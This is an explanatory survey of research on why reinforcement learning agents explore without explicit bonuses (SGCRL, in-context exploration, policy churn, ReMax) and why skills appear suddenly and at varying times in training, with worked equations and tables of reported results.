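After 9,000 episodes, the single-goal agent was still avoiding the patches, and the states it had visited were moving away from z. The random-goal agent did enter the patches. These new states already had no component along z, so training the critic to distinguish the older rooms from them did less to move the older rooms away from z. The older rooms' goal similarity did not approach 0 even after training had settled. Bastankhah and colleagues found that this agent often got trapped in small regions whose similarity had stayed slightly higher.

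This explains part of the advantage that Liu and colleagues found, but they made a different comparison. Their rival agent practised on a human-designed mix of easy, medium and hard goals, and random vectors may be much worse goals than those.

Another experiment separated learning from collecting data. An SGCRL agent updated its vectors on data that another agent was collecting at the same time. With data from R-MAX or posterior sampling, it learned to reach the goal, but not consistently. When the data came from a second SGCRL agent with different starting vectors, both agents learned to solve the task consistently. So the agent does not have to gather its own data, but it learns best from data gathered by an agent pursuing a single goal in the same way.

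### The resemblance to older exploration methods

SGCRL has no explicit rule for treating the unknown optimistically, but according to Bastankhah and colleagues, its starting vectors have the same effect because they make unvisited states resemble the goal until the agent learns otherwise.

This closely matches R-MAX's optimism about untried actions, with high goal similarity in place of the maximum reward. Bastankhah and colleagues compared checkpoints from SGCRL, R-MAX and posterior sampling in the simple setting. Before reaching the goal, SGCRL explored one candidate region after another, as R-MAX does. After reaching it, SGCRL switched to exploitation about as quickly as posterior sampling does once it has identified the right environment.

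The paper describes all three algorithms as keeping a set of possibilities and narrowing it down. For SGCRL, this set is implicit and consists of the states that still resemble the goal.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that the number of samples R-MAX needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. SGCRL resembles R-MAX, but Bastankhah and colleagues have not proved the same for it, and they name this as future work. Their Theorem 2 describes where the vectors end up but gives no limit on how many steps they take to get there. In the worst case, the agent in their simple model would have to visit each state to rule it out.

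### A room full of noise

A robot arm has endless possible positions, so the agent cannot visit every state. Bastankhah and colleagues suggest that a neural network helps because lowering the goal similarity of one state should also lower that of nearby states. The agent could then rule out a whole area after visiting part of it. Neural networks would therefore make the exploration more efficient, but would not cause it.

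To test this, they compared standard SGCRL with PPO+RND in a four-room maze of 11 by 11 squares. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm. RND (random network distillation) adds a curiosity bonus equal to one network's error in predicting another network's output for the current state. The error, and so the bonus, is larger for states the agent has seldom visited. Unlike SGCRL, PPO+RND also received a reward for reaching the goal.

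In one version of the maze, the state included an extra number. It was always 0 in three of the rooms, but in the bottom-left room it jumped at random between 0 and 11 at every step. The agent could not control this number, and it had nothing to do with the goal. In another version, the agent could move freely along an extra dimension, but the start and the goal were both at 0 on it. Bastankhah and colleagues divided each version into cells and measured the share of cells an agent had visited after 300,000 steps, averaged over at least five seeds.

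| Version of the maze | Number of cells | SGCRL: share visited | PPO+RND: share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 121 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Noisy room | 371 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Irrelevant dimension | 1,331 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

SGCRL covered slightly more ground than PPO+RND in the ordinary maze. It covered far less in the maze with the noisy room, where lower coverage is better because most of the extra cells differ only in the value of the random number. PPO+RND spent about two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as SGCRL did, even after it had found the goal.

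An agent can collect many of these cells by standing still while the random number changes, so the gap in coverage exaggerates how differently the two agents moved. They also differed much less in how often they reached the goal. In the ordinary maze, SGCRL reached it in 98% of attempts and PPO+RND in 90%. The noise reduced these rates by about 8% and 11%, respectively.

The comparison is still a real version of the imagined screen of random flicker, since two agents that explored the ordinary maze about equally well behaved differently once noise was added. It is weaker evidence about the role of neural networks, because both agents use them and PPO+RND differs from SGCRL in its learning algorithm as well as its bonus.

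### Goals that do not exist or look wrong

Exploring this way can leave new regions until last, because the agent is drawn to unfamiliar states only by their resemblance to the goal. If a region starts out looking unlike the goal, the agent isn't drawn to it, however new it is. In the experiment, the single-goal agent was never drawn to the patches that began orthogonal to the goal. If a real goal had been inside one of them, the agent would have searched the rest of the maze first.

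R-MAX avoids this problem by assigning the maximum reward to every untried action. SGCRL's optimism depends on its starting vectors, which in a neural network depend on the random initial weights and on how the network represents each state. If this account is right, uneven starting vectors will lead to uneven exploration, so an engineer could check the vectors for unevenness before training.

Unreachable goals are another hard case, and the two papers report different results for them. In one maze experiment, Liu and colleagues gave their agent a goal it could not reach. They wrote that it seemed to try to get there and then got stuck, leaving a fair number of states unexplored. They still thought impossible goals might be a way to encourage exploration, though probably not the best one.

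In Bastankhah and colleagues' simple model, an agent with an unreachable goal explored until it had covered the whole maze. By then every state had a goal similarity of about 0, so no direction was better than any other and the agent wandered at random indefinitely.

Theorem 2 suggests the second result but not the first. If visiting a place without finding the goal makes it less attractive, an agent should not stay stuck there. But the agents differed in several ways. Liu and colleagues used neural networks and did not rescale the vectors, while the later agent had a separate vector for each state and knew where every action would lead.

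The imaginary goal's vector never changed in the simple model, which may be an especially important difference. A neural network produces both the goal's vector and those of ordinary states, so an update that moves the vectors of nearby states can move the goal's too. Those states might then keep resembling the goal however often the agent visits them. Neither paper tests this explanation, but an experiment could do so by giving a network-based agent a fixed goal vector in the same maze.

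The conflict limits how far one can rely on the simple model. The model shows that vectors and contrastive learning are enough to produce systematic exploration under favourable conditions, but not that the full algorithm will always explore in the same way. The generalisation that helps a network rule out areas quickly might also keep it searching the wrong one.

### What the explanation helps to predict

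Someone who understood this mechanism could better predict *whether* an SGCRL agent will explore. They would expect systematic search if most states start with a high goal similarity, the critic uses separate vectors, and the agent aims for one goal throughout. They would expect much worse exploration if the critic used a table of separate similarities, and they would expect the agent to neglect regions that start out unlike the goal. Liu and colleagues' earlier intuition led to the wrong prediction even in the ordinary case.

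The account also helps to predict where the agent will go next. An observer could pause training, calculate each state's goal similarity, and expect the agent to head for a nearby region where the similarity is high. The displaced agents and the artificial patch both support such forecasts. But the observer has to look inside the critic during training. Before training starts, the networks' starting values give only a rough idea of the route, because each new batch of data changes the goal similarities that the agent follows.

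Predictions about timing are weaker. Exploration should give way to exploitation after the agent reaches the goal, but the theory does not predict how many episodes that will take. An observer could tell that the search was making progress because goal similarity would fall across the visited states. Predicting when the search would end would require a rate, which Theorem 2 does not provide.

The form of the behaviour remains the hardest part to predict. In the bin task, an agent trained with one seed flicked the block over the wall, while an agent trained with another picked it up. Both actions put the block in a state that resembles the goal, so knowing that the agent seeks goal similarity isn't enough to predict which one it will learn. Nor could anyone have predicted from this that an arm would punch the lid of a box. The theory describes which states attract the agent, but the movements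 it uses to reach them also depend on the physics of the arm and on what the policy happened to learn first.

All the tests involved agents that had to reach a goal, and most of the interventions were in small mazes. Bastankhah and colleagues did not study agents that maximise an ordinary reward. To apply the account to such an agent, a forecaster would first have to show that something like goal similarity was driving its behaviour.

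## When does exploration emerge in other learning systems?

Agents that maximise an ordinary reward can also learn to explore without a curiosity bonus or other built-in incentive. Their exploration can look much like SGCRL's, but it has different causes, so a forecast that works for one system may fail for another.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that an agent will learn to explore purely to earn more reward if three conditions hold:

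1. Tasks recur, so information from early attempts is useful later.
2. The agent remembers its earlier attempts.
3. Training gives an action credit for rewards that arrive much later (long-horizon credit assignment).

An agent that gets only one attempt at a task should choose whatever looks best, because it will have no later attempt in which to use what it learns. If it gets thirty attempts, it can benefit from using a few of them to look for a better option.

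### A transformer that explores from memory

One of their two test environments was a three-armed bandit, a set of three slot machines ("arms") that each pay out with an unknown probability. These probabilities stayed the same for a block of episodes and changed when a new block began. Each block had a 1/n chance of ending after each episode, so blocks lasted n episodes on average. The other environment was a gridworld, a small grid with holes to avoid and a goal to reach. Its layout also stayed the same for a block, and an agent that reached the goal in t steps earned a reward of 1/t.

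The agent was a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Transformers read data as a sequence of units called tokens. The tokens recorded the agent's recent actions, observations and rewards, so the number it could read at once determined how far back it could remember. Rentschler and Roberts started from a pretrained language model, Llama 3.2, and trained it to estimate the value of each action. The agent then always took the action with the highest estimate.

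All the training data came from a program that chose actions at random, so the transformer did no exploring of its own during training. In-context exploration emerged once it was trained, meaning that it adapted its behaviour to what was in its memory while its weights stayed fixed. SGCRL agents explore during training instead, while their weights are still changing. If engineers froze an SGCRL agent's weights, its goal similarities would stop changing and it would keep heading for the same places.

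Rentschler and Roberts scaled the rewards so that 0 is the average for random actions and 1 is the score of an oracle, an agent that already knows the best choice. They first varied how long the blocks lasted, with a memory of 1,024 tokens:

| Mean block length (episodes) | Transformer, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Transformer, gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
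| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

Thompson sampling, the bandit version of posterior sampling, draws a possible payout rate for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw.

They then varied the memory, with a mean block length of 30:

| Memory (tokens) | Transformer, bandit | Transformer, gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
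| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

The amount of memory an agent needs depends on the task. Cutting the memory to 256 tokens did no harm in the bandit but removed most of the reward in the gridworld, where each episode takes up more tokens. Someone who had tested only the bandit would have made a bad forecast for the gridworld.

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without recurring tasks or memory. But their main measure is reward, which also depends on whether the agent can use what it finds. Thompson sampling explores by design, and it too scored about 0 when every block lasted one episode, because there was no later episode in which to use the information. A low score can't show that the transformer had stopped exploring. Similarly, an agent with too little memory may try every arm but score low because it forgets the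 results.

The agents' movements in the gridworld are more direct evidence. In ten trials on one layout, agents mostly stayed near the start at first and later spread out towards more distant squares. The share of time they spent in holes fell from about 9% in the first three episodes to 0.2% after the seventh. But some agents never found the goal, and others found it early by chance and stopped exploring. The agents that failed worst kept walking into walls.

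### The condition that was not always necessary

To test whether long-horizon credit is necessary, Rentschler and Roberts trained agents to value only the reward from the current episode, which left them no incentive to gather information for later episodes. In the bandit, these agents did about as well as those trained with long-horizon credit, contrary to the original hypothesis. In the gridworld, removing long-horizon credit lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408, still far better than random.

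Their explanation is "pseudo-Thompson sampling". A network trained this way would normally estimate an arm's average reward, but they suggest that the transformer's estimates vary with the details of its memory, as if they were draws from a distribution. Picking the highest estimate would then resemble Thompson sampling.

The evidence that the agent's exploration resembles Thompson sampling is limited. Rentschler and Roberts ran the agent many times on the same bandit, filling its memory with random episodes before each run. Its choices varied between runs at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. But the random episodes could have caused the variation. The test also does not measure whether the spread of the draws matches the agent's uncertainty about each arm, as Thompson sampling requires. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of the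 mechanism.

A simpler explanation is that the agent estimates each arm's average payout and picks the highest. Suppose it has learned that every payout rate is equally likely, so it expects an untried arm to pay out half the time. If it tries an arm once and wins, its estimate for that arm rises to 2/3, so it stays. If it loses, the estimate falls to 1/3, so it switches to an untried arm. This agent tries several arms without seeking information.

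Rentschler and Roberts did not compare their agent with such a rule, but earlier results suggest that it would have done well. In *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), a greedy rule that started from an estimate of one half for each arm averaged 6.6 payouts in ten pulls of a five-armed bandit, while Thompson sampling averaged 5.7. The two were almost equal over 100 pulls, and Thompson sampling was clearly ahead only over 500. Beating Thompson sampling in blocks of about 30 episodes is therefore weak evidence that an agent explores.

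One could distinguish the two explanations by offering the agent one arm that it knows pays out 60% of the time and another that it has never tried. The greedy rule would never choose the new arm, because that arm's estimated payout rate is only 50%. Thompson sampling would have a 40% chance of choosing the new arm on its first choice.

### When agents learn not to explore

Duan and colleagues had already used reward alone to train agents to explore. Their method, RL², uses a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The network keeps this state across several episodes in the same environment and resets it when the environment changes. Training maximises the total reward over all those episodes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent therefore needs to explore quickly to get more reward in the remaining episodes.

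In one test, the agent had two episodes in each randomly generated maze, with the target in the same place both times. In small mazes, its successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, so it had remembered something useful. Sometimes it forgot the target and searched again. Performance varied greatly with the network's starting weights.

RL² did less well on a bandit with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where it averaged 439 payouts. The Gittins index, a method designed for bandits, averaged 464. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index, it matched that score. The network could therefore represent a better exploration strategy than the one it learned from reward.

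Training can fail much more badly when exploring means giving up immediate reward. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) used a bandit in which one arm always gave more reward than the average arm but less than the best one. To find the best arm, an agent had to give up a good reward for a while. RL² earned a total reward of 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling and 5.2 for random choices. It learned not to explore, even though it had recurring tasks, a memory and an objective that counted later rewards.

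Norman and Clune explain why training can fail to produce exploration. Early in training, the agent does not reliably return to the best arm even if it finds it, so exploring only loses reward. The agent therefore learns to stay with the safe arm. It then gets no practice in using what it might discover, so further training does not help.

They avoided the trap by training one policy to explore and another to exploit, then combining them. This method earned 127.7. They also tested versions of two of their three environments in which exploring did not reduce immediate reward, and the standard methods did significantly better in these versions.

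The three conditions are therefore not sufficient, as Rentschler and Roberts recognise. An agent that learns from its own actions can stop collecting the data that would show exploration to be worthwhile. Their agent may have avoided this trap because it learned from randomly chosen actions. If so, the same transformer might not learn to explore from data it gathered itself, even with the same tasks, memory and reward.

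### Scoring the best of several tries

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, changed the objective instead. Their method, ReMax, scores a policy by the best result that it would get in M tries. Suppose one of two arms pays 1 and the other pays 0, and there is a 75% chance that the paying arm is arm 1. If the policy picks arm 1 with probability p and gets two tries, its expected best result is

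0.75 × [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.25 × [1 − p²]

This is highest at p = 0.75, where it equals about 0.81. Always picking arm 1 gives only 0.75, because a second try on the same arm adds nothing. With a single try, always picking arm 1 is best. So the agent explores only because it has more than one try and does not know which arm gives the reward.

For larger problems, Nishimori and colleagues added this objective to PPO. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari video games, this version did better than PPO with a bonus for random behaviour. Their formula also allows fractional values of M, and values between about 1.2 and 1.4 worked best.

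The cause of exploration is less certain in these games than in the two-armed example. The method relies on changes in the critic's scores from one update to the next, rather than on a calculation of the agent's uncertainty. The objective also slows learning as the policy approaches certainty about which action to take, which keeps behaviour varied for longer even when the rewards are known. Either effect could account for some of the exploration.

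### Exploration from unstable learning

Changes in an agent's estimates can also cause unintended exploration. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn a value for each action and usually take the one with the highest value. On Atari games, a single update to the network changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of states. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000.

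This constant change, which they call policy churn, makes the agent try different actions even if it always takes the one it currently prefers. These agents usually also take a random action with a small probability ε. Schaul and colleagues removed each source of variety separately and then both together:

- With ε set to 0, agents still learned well in many games.
- With actions chosen by an older copy of the network, which changed only every 120,000 frames of play, performance sometimes fell.
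- With both changes, performance collapsed in most games.

Each version was run with only three seeds per game, and all of them still took some random actions during the first 2% of training. But the collapse is good evidence that churn drove exploration, because the agents could do without random actions only while their policies kept changing.

Churn probably comes from combining noisy updates with a deep neural network, in which an update for one state can affect all the others. When Schaul and colleagues replaced deep learning with a linear model partway through training, churn dropped sharply. They also found that agents need much less churn than they have. Copying the latest network about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so the amount of churn alone is a poor predictor of how well an agent will explore.

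*NFQ2.0* (2025) also reports good results without random actions on a pole-balancing task. Agents with ε set to 0 learned as fast as the others and produced the steadiest policies. This only weakly supports the role of churn, because the reward in that task guides the agent throughout each episode, so the agent may not need to explore much.

Other researchers treat churn as a fault. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) looks for ways to limit the harm it does to learning. An engineer who reduced churn to make training more stable might also remove exploration that the agent depended on. They would have little reason to expect this unless they knew that churn can drive exploration.

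### Movement before any training

A network's structure affects what an agent does even before the agent has learned anything. Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, studied agents whose policies were networks with random weights. Such an agent tends to move in a nearly straight line rather than wander aimlessly. This is because the network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so the agent takes almost the same action after each small step.

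Adamczyk proves a limit on how far the agent can stray from that line. In a simple environment where each action moves the agent directly, the limit after t steps is

½ × δ × L × t²

where δ is the largest possible step and L is the most that the action can change per unit of distance. If δ is 1 and L is 0.01, the agent is at most half a unit off course after 10 steps. After 100 steps the limit is 50 units, so the straight line is no longer a useful forecast.

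If a new random network chooses each action, the agent's path becomes irregular and spreads out slowly. In a simulation with a barrier and a narrow opening, agents with a fixed network often missed the opening, while those with a new network at every step took a long time to reach it. Agents that started with a fixed network and then switched to a new one at every step did better than either group.

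None of these agents seeks information, but their movements determine the first data a learner receives. The theory predicts the form of the behaviour in unusual detail, but only for a simple environment and before training starts to change the network.

### Teams with one shared goal

The method most similar to SGCRL is the multi-agent method of Nimonkar and colleagues, which they tested on simulated battles modelled on the video game StarCraft. The agents' only goal was to reduce the enemies' total health to zero. Each agent acted on its own observations, but all used the same policy network. As in SGCRL, a contrastive critic scored the actions.

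Two versions of PPO for teams received a reward of 1 for winning and nothing otherwise. They never won in four of five battle scenarios, while the contrastive method won 84% to 100% of the time. In the fifth, the contrastive method won 94% of the time and the better version of PPO won 36%.

The agents also learned skills in stages. They first fled to the edge of the map, then stood still and shot at approaching enemies, and later learned to retreat while attacking and to focus their fire on one target. Nimonkar and colleagues write that the team had tried several strategies by two million steps without winning once. However, they report an average win rate of 8% after one million steps in the same scenario, so some teams were already winning by then.

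They suspect that these agents explore for the same reason as SGCRL, but they did not change the representations to see whether behaviour followed. Their critic also measures the distance between two vectors instead of the inner product, so the proofs for SGCRL do not directly apply. Several other tests, all in one scenario, help narrow down the cause:

- Adding random actions, a bonus for randomness or noise in the network's weights did not help the better PPO version win a single battle.
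- Replacing the critic's two networks with one reduced the win rate after eight million steps from 82% to 31%.
- The critic normally receives the policy's probabilities for all the available actions. When it received only the chosen action, the team never won.

Separate representations therefore help, but teams can win without them. The last result involves a technical choice that is not part of the explanation of SGCRL. Nimonkar and colleagues think this choice affects how accurately the policy can learn from the critic. A forecaster who knew only about goal similarity would have had no reason to expect this choice to determine whether the team ever won.

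Randomness in the environment may also help agents explore. When the battles had random starting positions and unit types, both versions of PPO did better than in most of the standard scenarios, even though researchers generally consider the random battles harder. Nimonkar and colleagues suggest that the variety makes agents explore more widely. If so, agents trained with the same algorithm might explore well in varied environments and poorly in a fixed one.

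### The drivers compared

The table includes SGCRL for comparison. Some drivers of exploration are better established than others, and in several cases researchers inferred what removes exploration from a fall in reward or wins.

| System | Driver | Required conditions | What removes the exploration | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGCRL | Goal similarity, which falls in places the agent has visited | One hard goal; states that start out resembling it | Replacing the vectors with a table of similarities removes most of it | In training |
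| Transformer of Rentschler and Roberts | Uncertain: pseudo-Thompson sampling or greedy averaging, plus long-term reward in the gridworld | Recurring tasks; enough memory for the task | Single-episode blocks or too little memory reduce reward to the random level | In context |
| RL² | Reward summed over several episodes | Memory across episodes; exploration that pays off early in training | A high immediate cost of exploring | In context |
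| ReMax | Scoring the best of several tries | Uncertainty about rewards | Scoring a single try | In training |
| Policy churn | Noisy updates that change the preferred action in many states | A deep network; actions based on a recent copy of it | Acting on an old copy, with no random actions | In training |
| Untrained networks | Similar outputs for similar states | Small steps; a fixed random network | Drawing a new network at each step replaces straight paths with irregular ones | Before training |
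| Multi-agent goal-reaching | Probably the same as SGCRL, but untested | One shared goal; a contrastive critic | Giving the critic only the chosen action; a single-network critic weakens it | In training |

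## Why do new skills appear suddenly, and at different times in similar runs?

Researchers can know what drives a behaviour without being able to predict when it will appear. Even an agent learning to choose between two actions with one of the simplest learning rules can improve little for a long time, then improve quickly. The length of this delay can differ greatly between agents that start out almost alike.

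Suppose that one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The agent picks the rewarded action with probability

p = σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is a single number that training adjusts. The expected reward is then p itself. Gradient ascent changes θ at a rate equal to the slope of the expected reward, which is p(1 − p). A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

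dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, this rate is close to p². If an agent picks the right action once in a thousand attempts, p therefore rises by only about one millionth per unit of time. The agent rarely gets a reward to learn from, and when it does, the change in θ hardly affects p.

Integrating the equation gives the time that each part of the climb takes:

| Change in p | Time units |
|---|---|
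| 0.001 to 0.01 | 905 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 95 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 27 |

The whole climb takes about 1,026 time units, and for most of that time the agent seems to learn nothing. If p starts at 0.0005 instead, the climb takes about 2,027 units, but the last stretch still takes 27 units. An observer would need thousands of attempts to tell the two starting policies apart, yet one agent learns the skill about 1,000 units later.

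The wait also depends on the learning rule. The natural gradient method divides the change in θ by p(1 − p), which gives dp/dt = p(1 − p). The same climb then takes about 9 units, and halving the starting probability adds only 0.7. So you need to know the learning rule, as well as the task, the reward and the starting policy, to predict how long the agent will take.

### Plateaus in a small gridworld

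Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied plateaus in a neural network agent trained with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that performs gradient ascent on expected reward, with the gradient estimated from sampled episodes. The agent is a mouse on an 11 by 11 grid, and it earns a discounted reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in some episodes and on a random square in the others.

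Elliott and colleagues measured the agent's *regret*, which is the best achievable expected return minus the agent's own. An optimal policy has a regret of 0. They could calculate regret exactly because the mouse and cheese have only 14,520 possible arrangements.

Regret fell in steps. In a typical run, the mouse went through three policies and stayed with each for a while:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
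2. It went straight to the corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

The first policy eventually brings the mouse to the corner, because walls stop it from going further. But the mouse wastes moves pushing against them.

The second and third policies would look the same in tests that always put the cheese in the corner. Elliott and colleagues note that if training had stopped after about 2,000 updates in their example run, the agent would have sought the corner, though its designers probably wanted it to seek the cheese. Further training changed both what the agent pursued and how well it did so.

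The researchers trained agents in 12 settings, varying the discount factor and how often the cheese was on a random square, with 14 or 15 seeds per setting. In two settings, every agent went directly from the first policy to the third. In another, only some agents did, so the seed can determine whether an intermediate behaviour appears at all.

It had much less effect on timing. For agents that did reach the second policy, the number of updates this took was close to

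−180 + 688α + 15 / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and α is the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese. With α at 0.6, the formula gives about 736 updates for a discount factor of 0.97 and 988 for 0.98. A higher discount factor makes wasted moves less costly, so the agent has less reason to stop making them. Placing the cheese at random more often also delayed the change, perhaps because going to the corner then pays off less.

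The formula was never off by more than 9.1%, which shows that similar runs can keep close to the same schedule. Elliott and colleagues fitted it to runs they had already completed, so this does not show that it can forecast new ones. One likely reason the runs kept such similar schedules is that each update used experience from 9,600 copies of the environment running in parallel, which would average out much of the luck in individual episodes.

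### What singular learning theory adds

The two-action example shows how an agent can get stuck on a plateau, but not why the mouse adopted these policies in this order. Elliott and colleagues explain the order by extending singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. Sumio Watanabe developed this branch of statistics for models such as neural networks.

The theory describes an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the network's weights and revises these probabilities as it sees more episodes. It favours regions of weights with a low *free energy*, which is approximately

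F = nG + λ log n

where n is the number of episodes seen and G is the regret. The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures complexity. It is low when a large share of the nearby settings of the weights perform almost equally well, so that the policy does not depend on setting them precisely.

With few episodes, a simple policy can have the lower free energy even if its regret is higher. But n grows faster than log n, so regret eventually matters more. The learner switches from the simple policy to the better one at the number of episodes n* for which

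n* / log n* = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret)

Suppose a simple policy's λ is 100 lower than a complex policy's and its regret is 0.1 higher. The learner switches to the complex policy after about 9,100 episodes. If the simple policy's regret is only 0.05 higher, the learner switches after about 19,800 episodes.

If this theory is right, regret should fall in sudden steps and λ should rise at each step. Sudden falls in regret are weak evidence for the theory, because the two-action agent also has a plateau and a quick rise without any trade-off between performance and complexity. The prediction about λ is more specific. In 25 agents trained with the same settings, the estimated λ averaged 28 for the first policy, 126 for the second and 329 for the third, and it rose rapidly at the transitions.

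An increase in complexity is unsurprising, because the first policy ignores the positions of both mouse and cheese, while the third has to use both. But Elliott and colleagues estimated λ from how regret changes when the weights change slightly, not from a description of the behaviour, so its agreement with the policies' complexity supports their measure. The estimate also fell gradually after the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese, so the network was still changing internally while its behaviour stayed almost the same.

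The theorem's main weakness is that it describes the idealised learner, whereas real training follows a single path through the possible weights. Elliott and colleagues say the relationship between the two is still an open problem. They did not use the equation for n* to calculate when their agents would change policy. The theorem also needs a condition that holds in environments without randomness, like this gridworld, but may fail elsewhere. Applying it to a plateau with an imperfect policy requires checking a further condition in each case.

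### New behaviours in deeper networks

Skills can also appear suddenly as researchers make a network larger. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) varied the depth, or number of layers, of the networks in contrastive reinforcement learning, the many-goal algorithm from which SGCRL was developed. Most reinforcement learning work uses about two to five layers, but they used up to 1,024.

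Their most striking results came from a simulated humanoid body:

| Task | Layers | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 4 | Falls, or throws itself towards the goal |
| Reach a goal | 16 | Walks upright to the goal |
| Reach a goal beyond a wall | 64 | Struggles to get around the wall and collapses |
| Reach a goal beyond a wall | 256 | Vaults over the wall, or sits on it and worms its way across |

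In the task without a wall, the humanoid averaged about 13 out of 1,000 steps near its goal with 4 layers and 649 with 64 layers. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, which ranged from 8 layers in one maze to 64 in another. But Wang and colleagues mostly doubled the depth from one test to the next, so their results cannot show how sharp the change is between two tested depths.

The total size of the network is a poor guide to these gains. In the humanoid task, going from 4 to 8 layers of 256 units helped more than widening the 4 layers to 2,048 units each. The wider network has about 35 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while even a network with 32 layers of 256 units has only about 2 million.

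Bastankhah and colleagues found that SGCRL can explore using a simple list of vectors and no neural network, so it is not obvious why depth should matter so much in these results. Wang and colleagues tested whether deeper networks helped by gathering better data or by learning more from the same data. One agent collected all the experience, and a deep network and a shallow one learned from it without acting themselves. When the collector used a deep network, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the collector used a shallow network, both learners did poorly.

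A deeper network could therefore learn skills that a shallow one could not, and those skills took the agent to places that provided better data. This is compatible with an exploration mechanism that needs no network in a small puzzle, where an agent can store a separate vector for each state. But the humanoid's state consists of 268 numbers, so the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice and has to generalise.

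The quality of that generalisation affects where the agent tries to go. In a maze where the agent first had to move away from the goal, a 4-layer critic gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. A 64-layer critic gave scores that followed the path around the wall. The theory of SGCRL does not directly cover these agents, which trained on many goals.

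Adding layers did not always improve performance, so a forecast based on depth alone would have been wrong in some cases. SAC, with or without HER, gained nothing from more than four layers. When Wang and colleagues trained contrastive agents on fixed datasets instead of letting them collect their own data, going from 4 to 64 layers made performance much worse in two of three environments.

### The same skill at different times

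The clearest evidence that skills can emerge at random times comes from language models, not reinforcement learning agents. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of models with downloadable copies saved throughout training. These models learned to predict the next token in a text, with no environment to explore and no reward.

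Baherwani and colleagues examined ten models at each of five sizes, each trained with a different random seed. In one task, a model read the numbers from 1 to 9, followed by 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned the skill earlier on average, though models of the same size learned it at widely different points in training.

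The delay came from *attention*, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens it uses. To continue the sequence, a model has to look back at what followed the 8 the first time. Baherwani and colleagues compared the first saved copy of a model to have the skill with the copy saved just before it. In the later copy, several attention heads (units that each produce their own attention pattern) had developed patterns suited to the task.

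The researchers then inserted the later attention patterns into the earlier copy of the model. Changing the 16 most influential attention heads recovered most of the improvement. They had picked these heads because changing them helped on the same example, so some improvement was expected. But they left the rest of the earlier model unchanged, so it could already use the right information once its attention pointed there.

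A second experiment shows why such a pattern can be slow to learn. A small transformer received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depended on three of the original bits, and was 1 if an odd number of them were 1. A model that attends to only two of the three bits predicts no better than one that guesses, because the third bit is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

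The transformer learned the new bits in sudden steps, whose order and timing varied between seeds. When Baherwani and colleagues biased its attention towards the correct bits, it learned smoothly and almost immediately. Most of the delay therefore came from learning which bits to attend to.

Reinforcement learning agents could vary even more in when they learn a skill, because the seed also affects which data they collect. But the timing varied much less among the mice than among these language models. Researchers have to measure this variation for each system, which takes more than one training run.

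### Jumps that come from the scoring

Some improvements may look sudden only because of how researchers measure them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many reported jumps in the abilities of larger language models came from all-or-nothing scores and mostly disappeared under continuous ones (described in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2025). They accepted that some jumps could be genuine.

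Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 70% per token, it succeeds about 3% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. So when accuracy on individual tokens improves steadily, accuracy on whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

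The objection does not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance began to improve only once the model's error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level, even when measured with continuous scores such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained with different seeds still fell into separate groups under a continuous score.

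In the two-action example, the plateau remains if we track θ, which has no upper or lower limit, instead of p. During the climb, θ rises from about −6.9 to 2.2, and the first quarter of that rise takes 88% of the time. With the natural gradient, however, θ rises at a constant rate, so any suddenness comes from plotting p.

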